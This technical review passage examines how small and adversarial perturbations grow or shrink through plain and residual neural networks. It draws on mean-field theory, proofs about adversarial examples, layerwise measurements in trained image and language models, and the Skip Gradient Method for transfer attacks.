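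Below χ = 1 the network is in its ordered phase. Both inputs receive the same biases, which keep the signal at a steady length while the difference between the inputs decays. The relative perturbation therefore shrinks, which is the kind of dilution Hammoud and Ghanem proposed. But the layers also shrink every other difference, including the one between photographs of two different objects, so all inputs end up nearly identical. Above χ = 1 the network is chaotic, and nearby inputs separate until they reach an angle that doesn't depend on how close they started.

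*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) found that a deep network cannot be trained if it shrinks perturbations too strongly at the start. χ also governs how the training gradient changes as it passes backwards through the layers, so gradients vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones. Schoenholz and colleagues trained plain tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from many different weight variances. In the ordered phase, training worked up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, where ξ is the number of layers over which the squared distance between two inputs falls by a factor of e. At that depth the squared distance has fallen by a factor of e⁶ ≈ 400, and the distance itself by a factor of about 20. A trainable network of this type can therefore remove up to about 95% of a small perturbation before training. To train very deep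 networks, developers have to start near χ = 1, the edge of chaos, where small perturbations neither fade nor grow.

Even there, larger differences shrink. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the rule for smooth functions such as tanh. If ε₀ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two signals, then after l layers it has become

ε₀ / (1 + κε₀l)

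where κ grows with the size of the signal. Suppose κ is 0.02 and two photographs start with ε₀ = 0.5. After 100 layers their ε has halved to 0.25. A perturbation with ε₀ = 0.0001 has lost only 0.02% of its value over the same distance. Compared with the difference between the photographs, the perturbation has become about 1.4 times longer, even though its own length has barely changed.

Mean-field theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In layers of finite width the averages fluctuate, so each layer multiplies the squared distance by a slightly random factor. Caesar gives an example in which the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean squared distance over many networks stays constant, but in a typical network it shrinks by about 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. In tanh networks of width 64 that start exactly at the edge of chaos calculated for infinite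 width, the median squared gradient falls to 8% of its initial value over 96 layers. A slightly larger weight variance raises this to 83%. The squared distance between nearby inputs follows the same statistics, so narrow plain networks shrink small perturbations somewhat more than the standard theory predicts.

ReLU's slope is 1 for half of the neurons and 0 for the rest, so χ is σ_w²/2 however large the signal is. Without biases, the squared length of the clean signal changes by the same factor. With σ_w² = 1, for example, twenty layers shrink both the perturbation and the signal to about a thousandth of their original lengths. The initial weights and the depth therefore strongly affect the perturbation's absolute size but not its size relative to the signal.

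### What skip connections change

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, extended the theory to residual networks, leaving out convolutions and batch normalization. Their full model has two weight matrices in each branch, with variances σ_w² and σ_v². On average, a block multiplies the squared length of a small random perturbation by

1 + σ_v²σ_w² × (average of φ′(z)²)

The skip connection contributes the 1 in the average squared gain, and the branch contributes the rest. A branch with random weights responds in a direction unrelated to the perturbation, so it almost never cancels the perturbation. The average squared gain therefore can't fall below 1, whatever the variances. This supports the retention part of the claim, since a residual network with random weights does not, on average, erase a small perturbation, while a plain tanh network with random weights may.

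The clean signal also grows, and the table compares its growth with the perturbation's after l blocks. In the last row, the nonlinear function raises positive numbers to the power 0.8 and sets negative ones to zero.

| Function in the branch | Squared length of signal | Squared length of a small perturbation | Angle between two different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | proportional to l | grows as e^(A√l) | approaches a fixed angle |
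| ReLU | grows exponentially | grows exponentially at the same rate | approaches zero; 1 − cosine falls as 1/l² |
| power 0.8 | proportional to l⁵ | proportional to about l^5.3 | approaches a fixed angle |

For tanh, the constant A is proportional to the standard deviation of the weights. The exponent contains √l, so making the network four times deeper only doubles the exponent, whereas in a chaotic plain network the exponent would quadruple. A tiny perturbation grows much faster than the signal, until it is no longer tiny relative to the signal. Angles approach their final value at a polynomial rate in these residual networks, but exponentially in plain tanh networks away from the edge of chaos. Yang and Schoenholz describe the residual networks as hovering near that edge for many layers.

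Absolute growth is much faster in ReLU networks. With the variances that Yang and Schoenholz used in one simulation, σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, each block multiplies squared lengths by about 2.27. After 100 blocks the factor is more than 10³⁵, and their simulations overflowed after about 100 layers. A small perturbation still keeps its size relative to the signal, as it does in a random ReLU network without skip connections. Larger differences between inputs shrink relative to the signal. Ordinary ResNets use ReLU, so this row is the closest to practice.

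### Scaling the branches

The explosive growth has a simple remedy, which is to make the branches weaker in deeper networks. Suppose each branch has random weights and, on average, adds s² times the squared length of whatever it receives. Over L blocks the squared gain is then

(1 + s²)^L

For s² = 1 and L = 50 this is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the perturbation becomes about 34 million times longer. If the designer multiplies each branch's output by 1/√L, its contribution falls to s²/L and the squared gain becomes

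(1 + s²/L)^L

which tends to e^(s²) as L grows. For s² = 1 and L = 50 it is about 2.7, so the perturbation grows only 1.6-fold. With ReLU branches and no biases, however, the clean signal grows by the same 34 million in the first network and the same 1.6 in the second. The relative perturbation is unchanged in both.

Several theoretical arguments favour the factor 1/√L, according to a survey of the literature by Everett (2026) in *Transforming Rank*. Some concern stable gradients and others concern keeping the same training settings as models grow. Many leading language models nevertheless leave their branches at full strength, including Llama and DeepSeek models. Their signals don't explode because normalization fixes the size of what enters each branch. If the signal starts with squared length 1 and every branch adds s², it has squared length 1 + ℓs² after ℓ blocks. Normalization divides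 the perturbation by the signal's length on the way into the next branch, so that block's squared gain is

1 + s²/(1 + ℓs²) = (1 + (ℓ + 1)s²) / (1 + ℓs²)

Multiplying these factors together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and L blocks give 1 + Ls². For s² = 1 and L = 50 the result is 51, so the perturbation becomes about seven times longer, and so does the signal. (The calculation ignores the small part of the perturbation that points along the signal, which normalization removes.)

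These calculations apply to a perturbation that enters only at the input. A perturbation that enters at every layer, such as a change to all the weights, accumulates differently.

### Short and long paths

For two residual blocks whose branches have Jacobians J₁ and J₂, multiplying out the network's Jacobian gives

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

Each term corresponds to a path that passes through some branches and skips the others, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*). The first term, I, skips every branch and leaves the perturbation unchanged.

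In the example above, branch strength determines which paths contribute most to the squared gain. With s² = 1, every path contributes equally on average, and most paths pass through about half of the 50 branches. With branches scaled by 1/√50, the path that skips every branch and the 50 paths through a single branch each account for 37% of the squared gain, the latter as a group. Paths through at most two branches account for more than 92%.

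Veit and colleagues measured gradients along paths of different lengths in a trained ResNet with 54 blocks, using CIFAR-10. They sent the gradient backwards through k randomly chosen branches and through the skip connections everywhere else, 1,000 times for each k. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with k. They multiplied the average size by the number of paths of each length and found that nearly all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which are 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, so that the training used mostly short paths. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

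Multiplying the size of each path's contribution by the number of paths assumes that they all push in the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, a hundred paths add up to only ten times the size of one, so the method overstates the contribution of the most common path lengths. The true contribution could then come from paths even shorter than 5 to 17, although trained paths may be partly aligned. Everett avoids this problem by adding up all paths of the same length before measuring the size of the sum. In networks of 48 blocks with random weights, short paths again dominated, and weaker branches shifted the contribution towards still shorter ones.

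Attacks such as PGD use the same gradient, but taken with respect to the image instead of the weights. If short paths carry most of this gradient, an attacker who follows it mostly exploits the effect of a few branches on the image, and a 54-block network behaves like a much shallower one under such attacks. This fits the idea that skip connections make attacks easier to find, but Veit and colleagues ran no attacks.

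They also found that deleting any one layer of a trained 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting most single blocks of the trained ResNet made no noticeable difference. Deleting a layer is a far larger disturbance than an adversarial perturbation, but the result is evidence against assuming that skip connections make a network fragile.

### How many directions survive

The average gain does not measure how evenly a network treats different directions. A Jacobian may roughly preserve the size of perturbations in every direction, or amplify those in a few directions and strongly shrink the rest. Everett measures this with the effective rank, which is close to the network's width if all singular values are equal and close to 1 if one dominates. Each multiplication by a random matrix makes the singular values more unequal, and each ReLU zeroes out some directions, so the effective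 rank of a plain network falls with depth.

Skip connections slow this loss of rank because the identity matrix scales all directions equally. Everett demonstrated this by placing skip connections only around every fourth block. The rank fell through the blocks in between and recovered at each skip connection. The amount of rank that survives depends on the strength of the branches relative to the skip connections, multiplied by √L, so scaling the branches by 1/√L keeps the rank the same at any depth.

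The rank also depends on where the network normalizes. Today's transformers usually normalize the input to each branch, so the shared signal grows, each later branch contributes relatively less, and the rank levels off. The original transformer normalized the shared signal after each addition, which keeps every branch at full relative strength. The rank then collapses as fast as in residual networks with no normalization. A skip connection on every block therefore does not guarantee that most directions survive.

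Loss of rank shrinks a typical random perturbation but may make little difference to an attacker. Suppose a Jacobian of width 256 has three equal, nonzero singular values and the rest are zero. A typical random perturbation lies mostly in the 253 directions that the Jacobian erases, so its output norm is only about a ninth of what it would be if the perturbation lay entirely in the other three. An attacker who knows the weights can avoid this reduction by putting the whole perturbation in those three directions.

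Extreme loss of rank also prevents learning. Everett trained networks of many depths and initial weight sizes on CIFAR-10. Those that normalized the branch input kept an effective rank above 20% of their width, and all of them learned. Accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing in networks of the other design that started with an effective rank of 1% to 2% of their width.

### Adversarial examples before training

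An attacker's perturbation is not random, but random networks turn out to be vulnerable to it for a reason that a linear classifier already shows. Let the classifier compute w·x, the sum of the products of corresponding entries of w and x, and use the sign as the label. If w has a random direction in d dimensions, the output is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, since two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Moving x by a distance t straight against w changes the output by t‖w‖. The label therefore flips at a distance of about

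‖x‖/√d

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so a change of about 0.26% of its length is enough.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for any given input x and almost every random plain ReLU network, following the gradient flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the input dimension. The theorem requires the depth to be fixed and each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

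Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, dropped the requirement that the layers get narrower. The widths can vary greatly as long as the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. They prove that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large distance of the input, so the network is almost linear there and the argument above applies. The constants grow exponentially with depth. The proof also requires the narrowest layer's width to be at least, up to constants, the logarithm of the largest width raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers, which is far wider than any real network. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism but can't be used to certify that a given network has adversarial examples.

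They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. If the depth grows as a power of the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and adversarial examples become unlikely. This is the clearest case of dilution protecting a plain network, but the network's output then barely depends on its input. They left open how vulnerability changes between these two extremes.

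Later work removed the remaining width condition for fully connected networks, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026). That paper proves that in random convolutional networks, one gradient step finds an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d with a probability of at least 95%. The theorem assumes fixed depth, smooth activations instead of ReLU, and a number of channels that shrinks by a constant factor at each layer.

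None of these three theorems covers skip connections, but a result by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, suggests what would happen. For very wide ReLU networks with random weights, they prove that every entry of the whole network's Jacobian follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance ω^L/d, where

ω = σ_w²/2 for a plain network
ω = 1 + σ_w²/2 for a residual network

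In a network with no biases and one output, the output is typically about ω^(L/2)‖x‖/√d and the gradient's length is about ω^(L/2). Dividing the output by the gradient's length gives the distance at which the label flips. The factor ω^(L/2) cancels, so this distance is about ‖x‖/√d for both architectures. With σ_w² = 2 and L = 50, the residual network amplifies a perturbation 34 million times more than the plain one does, but a perturbation of about the same size flips the label in each. The argument is only heuristic for the residual network, because it assumes that the gradient stays nearly constant over that distance.

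### Adversarial training of plain and residual networks

Kumano and colleagues used their result to study the first steps of adversarial training. Their version adds to the usual loss a penalty equal to the largest change in output that a perturbation of size ϵ can cause. This change has an upper bound proportional to ϵ × ω^(L/2). For the same weights, the bound is higher for a residual network than for one without skip connections. The simplest way to reduce the penalty is to shrink the weights. In the theory, the variance of a plain network's weights falls steadily during early training, and it falls more slowly in wider networks.

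Shrinking weights hurt plain networks much more. For a network to be trainable, the squared gradient must not vanish or explode on its way back to the first layer. Suppose we allow it to shrink by a factor of at most 10,000. In a plain network σ_w²/2 must then stay above

0.0001^(1/L)

which is 0.63 for 20 layers and 0.91 for 100 layers. A plain network that starts at σ_w²/2 = 1, the best value for ordinary training, can lose 37% of its weight variance in the first case but only 9% in the second. A residual network has no such lower limit, because the gradient still passes through the skip connections when the branches fade. Kumano and colleagues conclude that plain networks are not generally trainable by this method if they are deep and narrow, and that residual networks are.

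They tested the prediction on MNIST with perturbations of up to ϵ = 0.3 per pixel. Under adversarial training, a plain network with 20 layers of 256 neurons could not fit the training images, but one with 512 neurons per layer could. Under ordinary training, plain networks reached high accuracy at every depth and width tested. The plain networks had no batch normalization, which could keep gradients from vanishing when weights shrink, so the result doesn't show that a modern VGG can't be trained adversarially. It does reverse the practical advice one might draw from the claim that skip connections preserve perturbations, since networks with skip connections are easier to make robust.

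### What training changes

Calculations for random weights predict some properties of trained networks surprisingly well. Yang and Schoenholz could predict which initial variances would give the best test accuracy on MNIST. For ReLU residual networks, the best variances were those that pushed different inputs as far apart as possible without numerical overflow. Everett tested the assumptions behind the √L rule on two sizes of the language model GPT-2, before and after training, and the results supported them. Kumano and colleagues report that width strongly affects robustness even after full training, as their theory suggests, although some of their other predictions become less accurate as training continues.

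It is less clear whether trained networks stay nearly linear around an input, as the theorems on adversarial examples require. Daniely and Schacham trained plain networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell odd digits from even ones, then attacked 1,000 images, each scaled to a length of 28 so that ‖x‖/√d is 1. For most images, they found an adversarial example within a few units. This distance roughly matches the prediction, but the test is weak because the networks were small and the task was easy.

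The theory mainly misses how training shapes the most sensitive directions, because it assumes that the weights are independent of the input, while training makes them depend on the data. Measurements by Maheshwari and colleagues let us estimate the effect. In a random network with 150,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a Jacobian with independent Gaussian entries, the best perturbation grows about 13 times as much as a random one of the same length. In their trained networks, DeepFool's perturbations grew about 40 times as much as random ones in VGG-19 and more than 50 times as much in AlexNet. DeepFool doesn't look for the perturbation that grows the most, so the true gap is probably larger. A plain network that barely amplifies noise, and so looks close to the edge of chaos, can therefore still greatly amplify an adversarial perturbation.

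## Measurements inside trained networks

In a trained network, researchers can measure directly what happens to a perturbation. They run a clean input x and a perturbed input x′ through the same network and compare the outputs of each layer. If f_l is the output of layer l, the relative perturbation there is

r_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

A rise in r_l from one layer to the next means the perturbation grew more than the signal did. Published studies use different versions of the formula for r_l, and the choice of version can reverse the result.

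Whether a perturbation grows or shrinks between layers can depend on the norm used to measure it. Suppose a perturbation changes each of a layer's 10,000 outputs by 0.01, then changes only one of the next layer's 10,000 outputs, by 1. The sum of the absolute changes (the 1-norm) falls from 100 to 1, the Euclidean length stays at 1, and the largest single change rises from 0.01 to 1.

The relative perturbation depends just as much on its denominator, the size of the signal. If a layer outputs −3, −2 and 0.1, and a perturbation raises the last output to 0.4, the relative perturbation in the 1-norm is 0.3/5.1, or about 6%. A ReLU then sets the two negative outputs to zero, which raises the relative perturbation to 0.3/0.1, or 300%, because the signal shrinks while the perturbation stays at 0.3.

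### Error amplification

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) reports that perturbations grew as they passed through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that runs several convolutions side by side but has no residual connections. As a defence, Liao and colleagues trained a second network, a denoiser, to clean up images before classification. Attacks that changed each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 cut the classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 14.4%. A U-Net denoiser reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was still only 13.8%. Measuring the relative perturbation layer by layer, they found that the small error left in the image became large in the top layers, which they called error amplification. They then trained the denoiser to match the classifier's top-layer outputs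 on the clean image instead of the image's pixels, and this defence won a competition at the NIPS conference.

They also tested a plain denoiser, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and has no skip connections. Its pixel error was more than twice as high (0.0360), but the classifier's accuracy on the same attacked images was 36.7%. With the weaker attack, limited to 4 brightness levels, accuracy was 51.4% with the plain denoiser and 20.0% with the U-Net. This fits the claim that skip connections preserve perturbations while plain stacks dilute them. However, the plain denoiser also diluted the signal: accuracy on clean images fell to 58.3%, compared with 75.3% for the U-Net. The U-Net also did better at both attack strengths when the attacker had computed the perturbations on a different classifier.

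In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the relative perturbation inside VGG-16, a plain network, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed it separately for each channel (the output of one convolutional filter) in the 1-norm and then averaged the values. The table gives the results for the last four convolutions under a PGD attack limited to 2 brightness levels.

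| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 10 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| ReLU 10 | 4.48 | 0.97 |
| Convolution 11 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| ReLU 11 | 5.84 | 1.12 |
| Convolution 12 | 1.09 | 0.32 |
| ReLU 12 | 20.60 | 1.08 |
| Convolution 13 | 1.48 | 0.23 |
| ReLU 13 | 11.11 | 1.78 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLUs cause the amplification and that convolutions counteract it. But a ReLU can't enlarge the perturbation itself. The ratio jumps because the ReLU removes part of the signal, as in the example with three outputs.

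Averaging ratios across channels may also explain part of the apparent damping by convolutions. Suppose two channels have clean outputs of 10 and 0.1, and the perturbation adds 1 to each. The ratios of change to clean output are 0.1 and 10, which average 5.05. If the next layer adds the two channels, its clean output is 10.1, the change is 2 and the ratio is about 0.2. The average ratio has fallen by 96%, although the total change divided by the total clean output was already about 0.2 before that layer.

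Comparing convolutions only with other convolutions largely avoids this problem. In the ordinarily trained network, the ratio rises from 0.72 to 1.48 over the last four convolutions, so this plain network doesn't dilute the attack. After adversarial training, the ratio stays between 0.12 and 0.32. Accuracy under this attack is 20.6% with ordinary training and 72.2% with adversarial training.

The same study compared attacks of different strengths. In the ordinarily trained network, raising the pixel limit eightfold increased the ratio at convolution 10 only from 0.47 to 1.18. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that intermediate layers remove noise. Saturation could also explain it, because a stronger attack may not be able to move the features much further once they look like those of another class.

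They also tried to damp the perturbation by multiplying the outputs of the 10% of channels that reacted most strongly to attacks by a factor below 1. A factor of 0.95 made the network somewhat more robust than damping randomly chosen other channels by the same amount, with similar clean accuracy. At about 0.7, clean accuracy collapsed, while the network with the other channels damped could still classify images. The channels that carry much of the perturbation also carry much of the signal, so a network can't easily damp one without the other.

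### Random noise and attacks

The best evidence that plain networks dilute perturbations comes from experiments with random noise. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to the input of individual layers in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The noise's norm was initially 10% of the signal's, and this percentage fell rapidly over later layers.

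They explain this with a result about a single weight matrix M. If M has n columns, one can rewrite the result to show that random noise, on average, changes its size relative to the signal x by a factor of

(‖M‖_F / √n) / (‖Mx‖ / ‖x‖)

where ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The top part is the typical gain over all directions, and the bottom part is the gain for the signal. Training tends to give the signal a higher gain than a typical direction gets. If the typical gain is 0.5 and the signal's gain is 2, noise that starts at 10% of the signal ends up at 2.5%.

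Other measurements of random noise in VGG networks gave different results. Maheshwari and colleagues found that the noise grew about threefold relative to the signal in a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. In the VGG-16 that Zhang and colleagues studied, the relative size of Gaussian noise peaked at the third convolution, dropped suddenly and then rose through the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the most sensitive channels, while Arora and colleagues measured whole layers, which may explain some of the difference.

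Yu and Tomasi compared plain and residual blocks using the interlayer cushion, which is the inverse of the factor above with the Jacobian of several layers in place of M. A higher value means that noise grows less. For the fifth of nine blocks in a 20-layer network, they report 0.20 with a skip connection and 0.00000027 without one. The second value would mean that noise grows almost four-million-fold relative to the signal in a single block, which is hard to believe of a network that classifies images well. Batch normalization probably explains the low value. If a block rescales its output using statistics of the current input, doubling the input leaves the output almost unchanged, so the Jacobian times x, which the formula treats as the signal, is close to zero. A skip connection adds x back, which raises the value whether or not the block is more stable.

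*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) compared random and adversarial perturbations of the same size in ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, both trained on CIFAR-10. The adversarial perturbations came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. In the first two of ResNet-110's three stages, each with 18 residual blocks, both kinds of perturbation mostly grew, the adversarial ones faster. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end. The paper normalized by the number of outputs in each layer and not by the size of the signal, so some of the growth may reflect a growing signal. This doesn't affect the contrast between the two kinds of perturbation, since both went through the same network and had the same normalization.

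The late growth is surprising because the last blocks stretch fewer directions than earlier ones do. To explain it, the study split each block's Jacobian into its singular directions, which are perpendicular input directions with gains σ₁, σ₂ and so on. If a perturbation has components α₁, α₂, … along these directions, its length after the block is

√(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …)

The adversarial perturbation's component along the most stretched direction was much larger at the final block than in earlier blocks. Random perturbations showed no such alignment.

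The effect can be large. In a block with 1,000 directions, where one has a gain of 5 and the others have a gain of 0.5, a random perturbation spreads over all of them and comes out at about 52% of its length. An adversarial perturbation of length 1 with a component of 0.6 along the high-gain direction comes out about three times as long. Testing this block with noise alone would therefore suggest that it is stable, even though it amplifies the attack. For the same reason, the fading of noise in VGG-19 is weak evidence of how a plain network handles an attack.

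Rothauge and colleagues don't know why the alignment occurs or how far it depends on FGSM. A likely reason is that the attack follows the loss gradient, which passes backwards through the last blocks first. Those blocks amplify the gradient along the singular directions they stretch on the forward pass, so the gradient favours pixel changes that reach those blocks along those directions.

The study also found that most singular values of an ordinary residual block are close to 1, so in many directions the skip connection passes a perturbation through and the branch adds very little to it. The skip connection alone does not explain this, because replacing a block's trained weights with random ones of the same overall size removed the large group of singular values at 1 while leaving the skip connection in place. In the trained network, the group narrows in the third stage, where more directions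 have a gain of zero.

### Where the growth happens

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, measured the relative perturbation in a VGG and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using 100-step PGD attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. The perturbation grew greatly through the layers with ordinary training, while adversarial training limited this growth. The difference between the two training methods increased fastest in the early layers.

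To test how much the early layers matter, researchers trained a network adversarially, froze its first layers, and retrained the rest from scratch in the ordinary way. In the VGG, freezing just the first two convolutions lowered the loss under attack to 26, compared with 70 when the frozen layers also had ordinary training. In the ResNet, freezing the first five convolutions lowered it from 44 to 20. Accuracy didn't improve as soon as the loss fell. With the first quarter of the ResNet adversarially trained, the network still gave wrong answers under attack, but with less confidence.

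The reverse experiment is more informative about plain networks. Bakiskan and colleagues trained the early layers normally, froze them, and then tried to train the later layers adversarially. The VGG, a plain network, failed to learn once they had frozen four of its 13 convolutions. The ResNet failed only once they had frozen 11 of the 17 on its main path. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation had grown too large for the later layers to learn from. If so, the VGG's first layers amplified the perturbation instead of diluting it. The results don't prove that the ResNet amplifies less, because the researchers trained the two networks with different optimizers and ran each experiment only once.

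Growth may also be concentrated in a few parts of a network. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each of the seven or eight transitions between consecutive stages of a network, they calculated how much the squared perturbation per output grew, and set an upper bound based on harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise. Growth exceeded the bound at one or more transitions for 87.5% of the attacked images, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly changed ones.

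Sorting their results by architecture shows almost no difference between the two families:

| Average over three datasets | ResNet-18 and 34 | VGG-11 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images exceeding a bound | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Largest growth factor as a share of the sum of factors | 70.6% | 69.8% |

If skip connections changed how attacks grow, they might also change where the growth is largest. That location depended heavily on the dataset. In all four networks, it was most often the final step to the class scores on CIFAR-10, and it was the step into the last convolutional stage on CIFAR-100. The families differed only on ImageNet, where the largest growth was in the last convolutional stage for the ResNets and in the first stage for the VGGs.

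The 70% figure overstates how concentrated the growth must be, because growth factors multiply. If one transition had a factor of 70 and seven others had a factor of 4.3 each, the largest would have a 70% share, yet the other seven together would multiply the squared perturbation by about 27,000. Yun and colleagues also don't divide by the size of the signal, so transitions where all the numbers get larger, such as the one to the class scores, can look like amplification. Comparing each transition with harmless changes corrects for some of this, but cropping or flipping an image alters its pixels far more than an attack does, so the comparison doesn't match perturbations by size.

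### Perturbations in language models

Jaca and colleagues worked out how each part of a transformer changes a small random perturbation. The feed-forward networks can amplify perturbations at every layer, and from the first few layers onwards they amplify even the average random one. They found the same behaviour in their 1.5-billion-parameter model and in Phi-4-mini, which is more than twice as large.

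In self-attention, averaging the token vectors can't enlarge a perturbation beyond what the weight matrices allow. Any further growth comes from shifts in the attention weights. These shifts would disappear if each token attended to only one other, but in this model attention stayed spread over several tokens. The largest possible gain of attention over the whole sequence was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

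Normalization divides the signal and the perturbation by the same number, so it can reduce the relative perturbation only by removing the part of the perturbation that points along the signal. Jaca and colleagues nevertheless describe normalization as the counterweight.

The skip connection preserves that part, which can then affect later layers. Suppose the perturbation turns the signal x into 1.01x. Normalization makes the two identical, so the branch outputs the same F for both. The layer's outputs are x + F and 1.01x + F, which generally point in slightly different directions. The next normalization doesn't remove this difference in direction, so later branches can respond to it.

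The perturbation's absolute size grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones, where the branches must have partly cancelled the copy carried by the skip connections. What remained was often too small to change the model's choice of words at first, but it persisted in the model's internal state. Once the model chose a different word, the texts with and without the perturbation diverged quickly.

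Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied larger changes. The residual stream is the running signal that a transformer's skip connections carry from layer to layer. The researchers took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They recorded the residual stream at the last word after the first layer, giving vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by

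A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's output moved. If the network passed the change on in proportion, the output would move steadily. For prompts with different meanings it instead barely moved at first, jumped sharply somewhere in the middle and then barely moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For prompts that differ only slightly in meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was closer to steady, which they take to mean that both lie in the same region.

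The researchers repeated the test on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Randomly initialized models, which have the same skip connections, showed almost steady change and no stable regions. Training therefore makes a residual network suppress many small changes that its skip connections carry forward. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

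A stable region does not guarantee safety, because the tests move only in a straight line towards the activation of another real prompt. An attacker would look in any direction for the nearest boundary, where a small change has a large effect on the output. The study did not measure how close that boundary is.

### Skip connections as a cause

None of these measurements isolates the effect of skip connections. A VGG and a ResNet also differ in depth, weights and often training method, any of which could change how a perturbation grows. Within a residual network, we can't tell from the length of the perturbation after a block whether the skip connection or the branch contributed more.

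Measuring successful attacks also hides differences between architectures. In any network, a perturbation has to change the class scores by at least the margin between them to flip a label. If attacks of the same size succeed against two networks with similar relative margins, the perturbations' overall relative growth from pixels to scores will be similar. This could happen even if a residual network carried the perturbation along its skip connections while a plain network rebuilt it at each layer.

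To test whether an attack depends on skip connections, an experiment would have to change them and leave the other weights alone. Rothauge and colleagues did this for a single block by multiplying its skip connection by a factor α, and the large group of singular values moved from 1 to α. This shows that the connection sets the gain in many directions, but they didn't send any perturbations through the altered network, so we don't know whether the attack depended on it.

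## Attacks that follow the skip connections

An experimenter can change the influence of skip connections by changing the gradient that an attack follows and leaving the network's weights as they are. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this for transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker can't see the target model's weights, so they compute a perturbation on a source model whose weights they have and try the perturbed image on the target. Ordinary PGD fools the source almost every time but often fails on the target.

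### Weakening the branch gradient

If g is the gradient of the loss at the output of a residual block, the gradient at its input is

g + gJ_F

The first term comes through the skip connection and the second through the branch. Wu and colleagues' Skip Gradient Method multiplies the second term by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

g + γgJ_F

The direction of the attack changes, but the forward pass doesn't, so the source model's output for each image stays the same. Suppose a block acts directly on the image and, for one pixel, the skip term is 0.3 and the branch term is −0.5. The sum is −0.2, so PGD darkens the pixel. With γ = 0.5, the branch term shrinks to −0.25 and the sum becomes 0.05, so the attack brightens the pixel instead.

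Each branch multiplies the gradient by γ, so a path through k branches multiplies it by γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, the paths through 5 to 17 branches that dominated Veit and colleagues' 54-block network would keep between 1/32 and 1/131,072 of their gradient.

Wu and colleagues first tried a cruder version on a ResNet-18, using 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs and changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The unmodified attack fooled a VGG19 target 52.52% of the time. When the gradient bypassed the last two branches through their skip connections, the success rate rose to 62.10%.

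The main tests used eight source models (five ResNets and three DenseNets) and ten targets, three of them adversarially trained. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best source of each type, with γ = 0.2 for the ResNet and 0.5 for the DenseNet.

| Target | Has skip connections | ResNet-152 source, PGD | ResNet-152 source, weakened branches | DenseNet-201 source, PGD | DenseNet-201 source, weakened branches |
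|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | no | 45.0 | 79.9 | 57.6 | 82.7 |
| Inception v3 | no | 26.6 | 57.2 | 36.0 | 65.5 |
| Inception v4 | no | 21.0 | 48.6 | 31.8 | 58.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | yes | 19.1 | 45.4 | 25.9 | 55.0 |
| SENet-154 | yes | 29.4 | 61.8 | 39.8 | 72.0 |

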